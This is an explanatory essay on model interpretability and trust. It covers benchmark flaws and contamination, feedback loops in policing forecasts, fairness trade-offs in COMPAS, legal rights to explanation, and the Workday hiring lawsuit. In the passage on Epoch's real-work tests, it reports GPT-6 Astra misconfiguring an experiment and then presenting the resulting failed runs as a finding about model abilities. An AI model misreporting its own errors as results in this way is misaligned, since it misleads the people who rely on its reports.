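Interpretation can help choose among models with equally good test scores. In the fruit example, looking at the weights is enough to tell which model uses softness. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for every required behaviour that the ordinary score does not cover, which works well when developers know in advance what to test for, such as a new green variety. Their findings also suggest that training can favour models with the right behaviour without lowering the ordinary score, because such a model may already be among those that score best.

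### When a model changes what it predicts

Test data come from before anyone used the model, but the model's predictions may change what happens next. Lipton gave the example of police departments that use crime forecasts to decide where to send officers. Such a model might predict accurately and still help sustain a cycle in which some neighbourhoods get too much policing and too many of their residents go to prison.

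Police records contain only the crime that police learn about, which depends partly on where officers are. Obermeyer and colleagues make the same point in passing when they compare health costs with other misleading labels.

Suppose that two districts have the same amount of crime. For historical reasons, the police have sent six patrol cars to the first and four to the second. Each car records five crimes a month wherever it goes, so the records show 30 crimes in the first district and 20 in the second. A model trained on the records predicts that 60 percent of recorded crime will occur in the first district. The department divides its ten cars in that proportion, and the next month's records match the forecast exactly.

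This can continue indefinitely, with an excellent test score every month. The problem gets worse if the department concentrates its cars where the forecast is highest. With eight cars in the first district and two in the second, the records would show 40 crimes and 10. A model retrained on those records would predict 80 percent of crimes in the first district, although the districts have not changed.

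An interpretation would show that the model relies on past records from each district. Everyone involved probably knew that, and it would not show whether the records reflected crime or patrols. A better metric would be more useful. In this example, dividing recorded crimes by the number of cars gives five per car in both districts, so the first is no worse. The calculation would be harder for real departments, because residents also report crimes and patrols may prevent some. Departments could instead survey residents about crimes they had experienced, or assign some patrols at random.

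Lipton offered the policing case as an illustration, without data, and the arithmetic here shows only that such a loop is possible. Its strength in a particular city depends on how much of the recorded crime is found by patrols and how closely commanders follow the forecasts.

Lipton also counted the pneumonia model as a case of this type, because using it would change the treatment on which its predictions depended. The world can also change independently of the model. In product recommendation, for example, new products constantly appear and tastes change. Frequent testing on recent data is often adequate for that kind of change, but it does not help with the police forecasts, because the recent data come from patrols guided by those forecasts.

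### When people game the measure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. This became known as Goodhart's law, and the usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Lipton gives the example of credit scores. They are supposed to show how likely someone is to repay a loan, but people have a reason to raise them because lenders use them to make decisions. One input is the debt ratio, the amount a person owes divided by their credit limit. Someone who owes $3,000 and has a $10,000 limit has a debt ratio of 30 percent. If they ask the bank to raise the limit to $15,000 and still owe $3,000, the ratio falls to 20 percent. Their score may improve even though they are no better able to repay a loan.

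FICO and Experian, two companies in the credit-scoring business, acknowledged that people could deliberately raise their scores and even suggested guides for doing so. Some ways of raising a score are fine for lenders, since a person who starts paying bills on time has become a more reliable borrower. But the score becomes less useful when people change its inputs without changing how likely they are to repay.

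A developer who can see how much each input counts can look for inputs that are easy to manipulate and reduce their weight, but borrowers can use the same information to work out what to change. In a 2011 technical report, FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, so an opaque model did not hide the problem in this case. To find out whether gaming has damaged the score, a lender has to check whether recent borrowers with a given score still repay as often as earlier ones did. This is an ordinary performance test on new data, but the lender gets the result only after making the loans.

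Lipton also described errors that someone causes deliberately. Researchers in image recognition had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a photograph. The networks did well on held-out photographs because nobody had altered those to fool them. A test that includes such attacks can measure this weakness, at least for the attacks its designers know about.

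Developers of language models want high benchmark scores because they attract attention and customers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares models trained with a benchmark in mind to high school students whose teachers prepare them for the SAT. Recent coding benchmarks show how this kind of training can make a score lose its meaning, and they also show problems unrelated to gaming.

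### Coding benchmarks in 2026

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. Each problem comes from a bug report or request that the project's programmers had already resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change. It passes if the change satisfies hidden tests, some for the fix itself and others to check that nothing else has broken.

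The benchmark became a standard part of new model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26 others, the tests checked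 for features that the description had not specified.

The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI judged them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A model that solved everything else would score about 84 percent, and the best models were already close to that. Further gains might mean that a model had somehow learned what the faulty tests checked for.

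OpenAI found evidence that models had seen some of the test problems in training. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized details of each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. Google's model did this for one problem given only its identification number. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it, because they had learned details that the description left out.

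OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate on all 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If both figures are right, a model with the top score must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the benchmark's tests accept incomplete fixes, so a broken task can raise a score as well as lower it.

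Even flawless tests of this type would check only whether code works. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding benchmark, designed to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. Lu, Pan and colleagues work for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and decided what would lead them to reject a solution.

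A solution has to work without breaking anything else, and it can also fail for changing code unnecessarily. If the model writes its own tests, graders run them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges qualities such as readability. To avoid the "get_annotation" problem, another language model adjusts the hidden tests to fit names and other harmless details in the solution.

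One task is to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was exactly right, so the code would have passed a test of what the program prints. But it broke the maintainer's rules, because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, at only 13.4 percent.

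FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, again grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them into the project. Lu and colleagues said in June that they did not plan to publish the tasks, so as to keep them out of training data. Withholding the tasks also makes it harder for outsiders to look for mistakes like the ones OpenAI found. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

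Better tests and closer checks of existing tests exposed these problems, rather than interpretation of the models' internal workings. The closest to an exception was a clue in the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. While solving one problem, the model mentioned an option introduced in a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this option, but the problem description did not explicitly ask for it. OpenAI then investigated contamination by questioning models and reading their answers, which requires no knowledge of how they work inside.

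### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In the round published in October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

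Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models were 65 percent of the way to automating the work. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and the unmet requirements may have been the hardest ones. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models in its experiment could produce, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

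A second round, with newer models, followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for employees. Even the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, did not meet it.

Again, a better test revealed the gap. The graders could see from the work that the models fell short, without needing to know how the models had produced it. An interpretation might help explain why they fell short.

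A single index can also hide differences between models, because it combines scores for different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee compares two models from the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Separate scores for each skill would be more useful to a buyer than a single total, though they would still come from benchmark tasks.

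Overall rankings on professional tasks can also hide a model's weakness at a particular kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields that include chip design, finance and law, but describes it as bad at software engineering. An employer would learn more from testing the models on its own work than from an overall ranking.

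Tests based on professional work also leave out parts of the job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of these tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expected models with higher scores to be more useful. But the tasks were well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that a model could take over a whole job.

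## Ethics and law as goals that resist measurement

Lipton's hiring example has three goals: productivity, ethics and legality. Only productivity has an obvious score, or at least a usable stand-in. An employer could use performance reviews, sales, or past hiring decisions, which Li and colleagues used. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton asks how anyone would write "a function that measures ethics or legality".

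A function that measures fairness is hard to write, partly because people disagree about what a fair system would do. Standards that each seem reasonable can also conflict, so no system could meet all of them. In both law and ordinary morality, people often judge a decision by its reasons as well as its outcome, while a test score reflects only the outcome. Interpretability can matter a great deal when a decision is judged by its reasons, but it does little to settle disagreements about fairness and does not remove conflicts between standards.

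### Disagreement about the standard

Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. One product, COMPAS, scores each defendant's risk from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it and concluded it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have received a low-risk score.

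Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with a different test. Among defendants with high-risk scores, Black and White defendants reoffended at about the same rate, so a high score meant the same thing for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS passed Northpointe's test but failed ProPublica's.

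The two sides disagreed about which test mattered, so more data would not have settled the argument. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Some people would reject both tests. Lipton suggested in a 2016 footnote that punishing people according to their predicted risk is usually unethical, and better predictions would not answer that objection.

Employment law has a similar dispute over *disparate impact*, the American doctrine that a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, told its staff to close all its disparate-impact investigations, according to Maatman,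 Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workers can still bring private lawsuits on the same grounds. A developer who wanted to include legality in a hiring model's score would have to decide how much weight to give unequal outcomes, and the government and the courts currently treat such outcomes differently.

### Standards that cannot all be met

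Someone who accepted both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's would still have a problem. For any model that sorts people into high and low risk, Chouldechova shows that

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The terms describe one group of people at a time:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
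- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the model rated high risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but whom the model rated low risk.

The formula follows from counting the people rated high risk. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the model rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. It also mistakenly rates (1 − p)N × FPR of the others high risk. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of mistaken to correct high-risk ratings is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for FPR gives the formula.

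Northpointe's test requires both groups to have the same PPV. ProPublica's requires them to have the same FPR and the same FNR. If PPV and FNR are equal but the base rates differ, the formula forces the false positive rates apart. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 25 percent, and the model has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
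| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 350 | 175 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 150 | 75 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

A high-risk rating is correct 70 percent of the time in both groups. But a person who will not reoffend is three times as likely to receive one in group A as in the other group.

Developers could try to lower group A's false positive rate to 10 percent, which would mean rating only 50 of the group's non-reoffenders high risk. If they kept the PPV at 0.7, the model could then rate only about 117 reoffenders in group A high risk. It would miss 77 percent of the group's reoffenders, compared with 30 percent in group B. If they could keep the FNR at 0.3 instead, the PPV in group A would rise to 350/400, or 87.5 percent, and a high-risk rating would be stronger evidence of reoffending in group A than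 in group B.

Apart from trivial cases, a model can avoid the conflict only if the base rates are equal or it never rates a non-reoffender high risk. In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended within two years, so in practice COMPAS could have passed both tests only if everyone it rated high risk had reoffended. Those rates come from official records, which may reflect how closely police watch different groups.

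The difference in error rates matters more for some uses of the ratings than for others. Chouldechova considers a rule under which a court gives the longest permitted sentence to everyone rated high risk and the shortest to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If sentences range from 2 to 12 months, the non-reoffenders in group A serve 10 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 2 months longer on average. But some programs use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and in those programs a mistaken high-risk rating may benefit the person rated.

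Another standard, *statistical parity*, requires a model to select the same share of each group. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. If the model in the table were choosing people to interview, it would select half of group A and a quarter of group B, so it would fail this standard too.

Understanding the model would not remove any of these conflicts, because the formula holds for a single line of arithmetic as much as for a large neural network. Someone has to choose a standard, but developers can then often apply it without understanding the model. According to Fazelpour, they can impose it as a constraint during training, add a penalty to the training objective, or set a different cutoff for each group afterwards. As with interpretability, this may reduce accuracy only slightly.

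### Reasons as well as outcomes

Setting different cutoffs for different groups can make outcomes more equal, but it treats people differently because of their group, which discrimination law also restricts. Lipton pointed out in 2018 that the reasons for a decision often matter in society. A death is murder if the killing was intentional, but may be manslaughter if it was not. Similarly, whether an employer's rejection of someone was legal depends partly on whether race was a direct or indirect reason for it.

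A metric calculated from outputs and labels cannot show whether a model's reasons for a decision are ethical or lawful. Suppose that two hiring models reject the same people in the test data. One rejects applicants who lack a required licence. The other rejects applicants from a college that most of the Black applicants attended, and nobody from that college in the data has the licence. The two models have the same accuracy, AUC and error rates for every group. They would treat a licensed graduate of the college differently, but the test data contain no such person.

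What counts as a model's reason is less clear. A hiring model of this kind has no motive in the ordinary sense, though a person who discriminates may have one. The nearest equivalent is the inputs that affected its output. If race is one of them, anyone with access can check the weight the model gives it, or change it and see whether the output changes. Indirect reliance is harder to identify. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over hiring software, the plaintiffs argue that Derek Mobley's degree from Morehouse College could have indicated his race, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Another plaintiff alleges that such tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave.

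An interpretation could show that a model lowers the scores of people with gaps in their employment. The legal argument needs this fact, but people still have to decide whether the practice is unlawful. A gap may be a sign of illness, but it may also mean that an applicant's experience is out of date, and a court might have to decide whether the job justifies taking the gap into account.

### Legal duties to explain

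Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses someone credit to state the specific, principal reasons. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Lenders usually list up to four reasons from a standard set, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits.

A lender with a simple points system can produce this list directly by finding the inputs on which the applicant lost the most points, while one with an opaque model needs a post-hoc method to estimate which inputs mattered. Federal law has no comparable general rule for rejected job applicants.

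The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Scholars argued for years about whether it also creates a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation only in its non-binding preamble, but a binding article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

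In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on what that information must include. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit too weak. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must receive enough information to understand and challenge the decision.

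The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German privacy site. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If a company believes the information includes a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

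The ruling therefore does not require full transparency into the mechanism. A post-hoc explanation could satisfy it, but only if the explanation describes what the system actually did. That condition may be hard to meet with a method such as LIME, which only approximates the real model.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems and seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide, notes that the right also covers decisions in which a person takes part, and that the organisation using the system, not the developer, must provide the explanation.

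On a plain reading of the Act, this right, set out in Article 86, has applied since August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments that postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems on this list to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth.

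In practice it may be hard to use before December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so an employer could argue that its system does not yet count as high-risk. They also include the developer's duty to supply the information an employer would need to explain a decision.

### What makes an explanation contestable

A right to an explanation is of limited use if nothing can be done with the explanation. Lipton therefore requires that an explanation make claims that could turn out to be false, and that there be a way to change the decision if they are.

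Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her card balances are too high compared with her limits. She checks her credit report and finds another person's card on it. The credit bureau removes the card, and the lender runs the application again, which could change the result. The explanation gave her a claim she could check, which she would not have had if the lender had told her only that her overall profile was weak.

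The same test applies to hiring software. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application. It reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). A list of the skills the software found would help a rejected applicant far more than the rating "low", because the applicant could point to one it had missed. The applicant could do this without knowing how the software extracts skills from text.

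Legal rights differ in how well they meet Lipton's second condition. For the decisions it covers, the GDPR generally entitles people to ask for human intervention and to contest the result. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them only to an explanation, so anyone who wants to overturn a decision must use another law. In the United States, being told why credit was refused may help someone correct a mistake, but the lender does not have to reconsider a refusal based on an accurate record.

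An explanation can meet both conditions and still be wrong about the model. The applicant's balances may really be too high, and she may be free to dispute them, even if they had little to do with her refusal. Lipton left open how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and not "merely appeasing". The European court's requirement that an explanation describe the procedure "actually applied" addresses this gap in principle, but someone still has to check that the explanation matches the procedure.

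### Auditing outcomes without opening the model

Finding discrimination may not require explanations. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation was probably the wrong remedy, and that outside auditors could examine a system's inputs and outputs without studying its internal workings. In their view, people who have been harmed mostly want something done about it.

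There is strong evidence that a system can be checked for bias without examining its internal workings. ProPublica, Northpointe and Chouldechova all analysed COMPAS this way, using scores, outcomes and race. Obermeyer and colleagues also found the bias in the health-cost software from its scores and patients' later records. An auditor who can run a system on new inputs can do more. For instance, submitting the same résumé with two different college names can show that the name affects the result, even if no one can say why.

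Some jurisdictions already rely on audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 a day, but that a state audit in December 2025 found fault with the law's enforcement.

One difficulty is that audits need a lot of data. Suppose a tool recommends 12 percent of younger applicants and 10 percent of older ones. In an audit of 500 people from each group, the standard error of the difference is

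√(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.10 × 0.90/500) ≈ 0.020

or about 2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 6 points, so the auditor could not rule out that the tool treats both groups alike. With 50,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 2.4 points. A single employer may never have enough applicants to detect a difference that would be obvious across all of a software company's customers.

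Averages can also hide discrimination within a group. Suppose a tool recommends 20 percent of men, 30 percent of women without children and 10 percent of mothers. If half of the female applicants are mothers, the tool recommends 20 percent of women overall, and an audit by sex shows no difference. An auditor would find the problem by comparing mothers with other women, but would have to think of that comparison first. Someone reading the model might notice the problem without looking for it, but only if the model were simple enough or the relevant inputs were obvious.

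Audits are least suited to finding the reasons for a system's decisions and to checking individual cases. A difference between groups does not show what caused it. The cause matters because an employer can often defend the difference by showing that the practice serves a real need of the job, and that may depend on whether the gap comes from, say, a required licence or graduation year. Auditors can investigate by removing one input at a time, and an interpretation may help them choose which to try first. But even a perfect audit of a million applications would not show one applicant that the software had misread her résumé.

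### Mobley v. Workday

The lawsuit against Workday shows how hard it can be to get the data for an audit. The plaintiff, Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and that every company rejected him, sometimes within hours. The judge dismissed claims that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

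For the age claim, the plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. They do not have to explain how the software works, though an explanation might help them prove causation. In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the claim together. She reasoned that the central issue, whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants, could be decided with evidence common to all of them.

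The plaintiffs have struggled to obtain that evidence. In May 2026 another judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge held that Workday had not waived the privilege by publicising that it tests for bias. She also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand it from them. She did order Workday to produce demographic reports about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools.

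Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias tests so that the results stay privileged. If companies follow this advice, the people best placed to audit hiring software will often be unable or unwilling to publish what they find.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

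Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from the nearly 500 that had not. One might expect a difference if the features were causing the rejections. But this comparison relies on the accounts of people who joined the case because employers had rejected them. It would be much more informative to compare how often each kind of employer rejected older and younger applicants, which requires data on age.

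Judge Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Some lawmakers have tried to make such cases easier to resolve. The EU's July 2026 amendments give organisations more room to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, Mills reports. An employer there could not escape responsibility by blaming software it does not understand.

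### When the stated reason hides the real one

People who use a model's output may also explain their decisions without mentioning the model. A recruiter who sees that a model rated an applicant a "low" match may read the résumé less carefully, reject the applicant and sincerely cite a lack of experience. Article 86 of the AI Act addresses this by requiring employers to explain the system's role as well as the decision.

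A list of reasons can mislead even if every item on it is accurate. Suppose a lender's model deducts 30 points from an applicant for high card balances, 20 for late payments, 15 for a short credit history and 10 for recent loan applications. It also deducts 2 points for each of 40 small details about where she lives and shops. The lender reports the four largest deductions, as the rules appear to require. These total 75 points, less than the 80 points deducted for the 40 details it leaves out.

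If those details together act as a stand-in for race, the notice would not show it. The applicant could check all four reasons, find them correct and conclude that the decision was fair. An auditor who compared approval rates by race might notice a disparity without knowing its source. Someone who could read the whole model could then trace the disparity to the 40 inputs and test the model without them.

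## What it means to trust a model

Researchers often give trust as a reason for making models interpretable. A loan applicant who finds every reason in a lender's notice correct may come to trust the lender's model, even if the notice left out most of what drove the decision. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* suggests four things trust might mean: confidence that a model performs well, a feeling of ease with it, confidence that it will serve people's real goals, or a willingness to give up control to it. Someone can trust a model in one of these ways but not another.

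### Confidence that a model performs well

If trust is only confidence in a model's performance, interpretability may be idle. The argument is short:

1. To trust a model is to be confident that it will perform well.
2. A high score on enough held-out cases gives people good reason for that confidence.
3. So people have good reason to trust an accurate model without understanding it, and an interpretation would add nothing.

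Suppose a post office tests a machine on 100,000 envelopes from its own mail, and the machine reads 99,900 of the postal codes correctly. The manager can expect about one error per thousand letters. Studying the machine's weights would hardly improve that estimate.

The argument is weaker when the test differs from the model's actual use. The pneumonia model predicted deaths accurately in past records but would have misjudged asthma patients if doctors had treated them differently. A defender could reply that such a model was never accurate enough, because only accuracy in use counts. The argument then holds, but no one can tell from a test score on past records which models are accurate enough.

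### A model that is right half the time

Even a test that closely matches the job may leave out something a user needs. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right 50 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss. Its errors may follow a pattern, even though it seems that nobody could trust the model to be correct. For instance, a credit-scoring model may be right more often about some groups than others.

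Suppose a lender tests such a model on 1,000 past borrowers. It predicts correctly for 400 of the 500 with long credit histories, but for only 100 of the 500 with short ones. Its overall accuracy is 50%. Flipping a coin would probably give about the same accuracy, but with roughly 250 correct predictions in each group.

A lender who knows only the overall accuracy has no use for either the model or the coin. A lender who also knows that the model is usually right about people with long histories and usually wrong about people with short ones can follow it for the first group and send the second to a loan officer. If the officer is right about 65 percent of people with short histories, the lender makes 400 + 325 = 725 correct decisions. The lender could also reverse the model's answers for short histories, which would have been right 400 times out of 500, but that would be risky without knowing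 why the model did so badly. Knowing where the model fails makes the same model useful, but no such knowledge would make the coin useful.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and is not really about its general performance. This seems too strong as a general rule, since the post office manager can reasonably trust the machine without knowing which letters it will misread. It fits better when errors are common and the user has to decide case by case whether to rely on the model.

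In Jacovi and colleagues' example, an explanation reveals the pattern. A lender who knew which groups to compare could also find it by calculating the model's accuracy for each one. They mention another option, a model that attaches a realistic probability to each answer.

### Feeling at ease

People may also say they trust a model because they feel comfortable with it. Unlike accuracy, comfort is a property of the person rather than the model. An interpretation might well make someone more comfortable, but so might a familiar brand or an attractive interface.

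In an experiment with doctors, Ghassemi and colleagues showed in 2018 that an interface could raise the doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Interpretability tools carry a similar risk. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, were prone to trust models for bad reasons.

Feeling comfortable with a model has practical value, because a doctor who feels uneasy about a good tool may not use it. But if trust were only comfort, a developer could increase trust without improving the model or giving anyone accurate information about it.

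### Confidence about the real goals

Lipton's third suggestion is that trust concerns people's goals in using a model, which may differ from the objective it was trained on. Returning to crime forecasting, Lipton pointed out that people may trust a model to predict accurately but not to account for racial bias in its training data or for its own effect on policing.

A police chief and a resident may both believe a forecast that one district will have 60 percent of next month's recorded crime, since earlier forecasts came true. The chief might then decide to send 60 percent of the patrols there, and the resident might object that the records partly reflect where officers already go.

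To defend the decision, the chief has to show that recorded crime is a fair measure of crime, that patrols are a good response to it, and that the benefits outweigh the harm to people who live there. The forecast's accuracy supports none of these claims. Even if the forecasts measured crime perfectly, the resident might reject the plan because they think the district needs street lighting or youth programs more than arrests, and understanding the model better would not settle that disagreement.

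The psychologists Malle and Ullman found a similar division in how people ordinarily talk about trust. It can mean trusting someone to be reliable and capable, which they call performance trust, or to be sincere and ethical, which they call moral trust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) applies the distinction to weapons. How well a system finds and hits targets may be no guide to how it handles the risk of killing civilians, so giving each system a single trustworthiness rating would be misleading.

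### Willingness to give up control

Finally, trust may mean being comfortable letting a model decide without a person checking each case. Lipton suggested that this depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model's mistakes fell on cases that people also get wrong, handing over control might not make decisions any worse.

A driver who lets a car steer itself but watches the road with both hands near the wheel has given up little control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* similarly says that, beyond a certain point, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust that person.

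People can hand over control to a model without much confidence in it. A clinic with no radiologist at night might let software decide which scans are urgent because otherwise they would all wait until morning. A judge, on the other hand, might think a risk score is more accurate than any human estimate and still believe that a person should decide who goes to prison. Whether people give up control depends on the alternatives and on who they think should be responsible, and a better understanding of the model might not change their decision.

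### Contracts and warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust makes these differences easier to state. It begins with vulnerability, in that a person can trust a model only if they recognise that using it could lead to something bad. A loan officer who uses a credit score is vulnerable because the borrower may default. Someone who already knows the answer and asks a model out of curiosity risks nothing, so trust is not involved.

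People trust a model in order to anticipate what it will do when they cannot be certain. The behaviour they expect from it, whether stated or implied, is the *contract*. A model that can fulfil a contract is *trustworthy* with respect to it. A person trusts the model with respect to that contract if they believe the model can fulfil it and accept being vulnerable to what the model does. They distrust the model if they believe it cannot fulfil the contract and so refuse to be vulnerable. Someone who has no opinion neither trusts nor distrusts it.

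Contracts explain how one person can both trust and distrust the same software. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, who studies how people work with machines. He was equally sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and that it would crash on long ones. Similarly, the police chief and the resident can agree that the model meets a contract to forecast recorded crime but disagree about whether it meets one to help distribute patrols fairly. Problems are likely when a user assumes a contract that the developer never meant to offer, so Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state their contracts explicitly.

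On this definition, trustworthiness is a property of the model and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that the concept is still contested. They note that in the wider literature, some researchers use the word to mean a property of the system, while others mean a user's perception of it.

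Trust in a model is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and *unwarranted* otherwise. Suppose a company builds an accurate model and gives it an elegant interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface will not be let down, since the model is accurate. But the trust is unwarranted, because the user would trust an inaccurate model with the same interface just as much.

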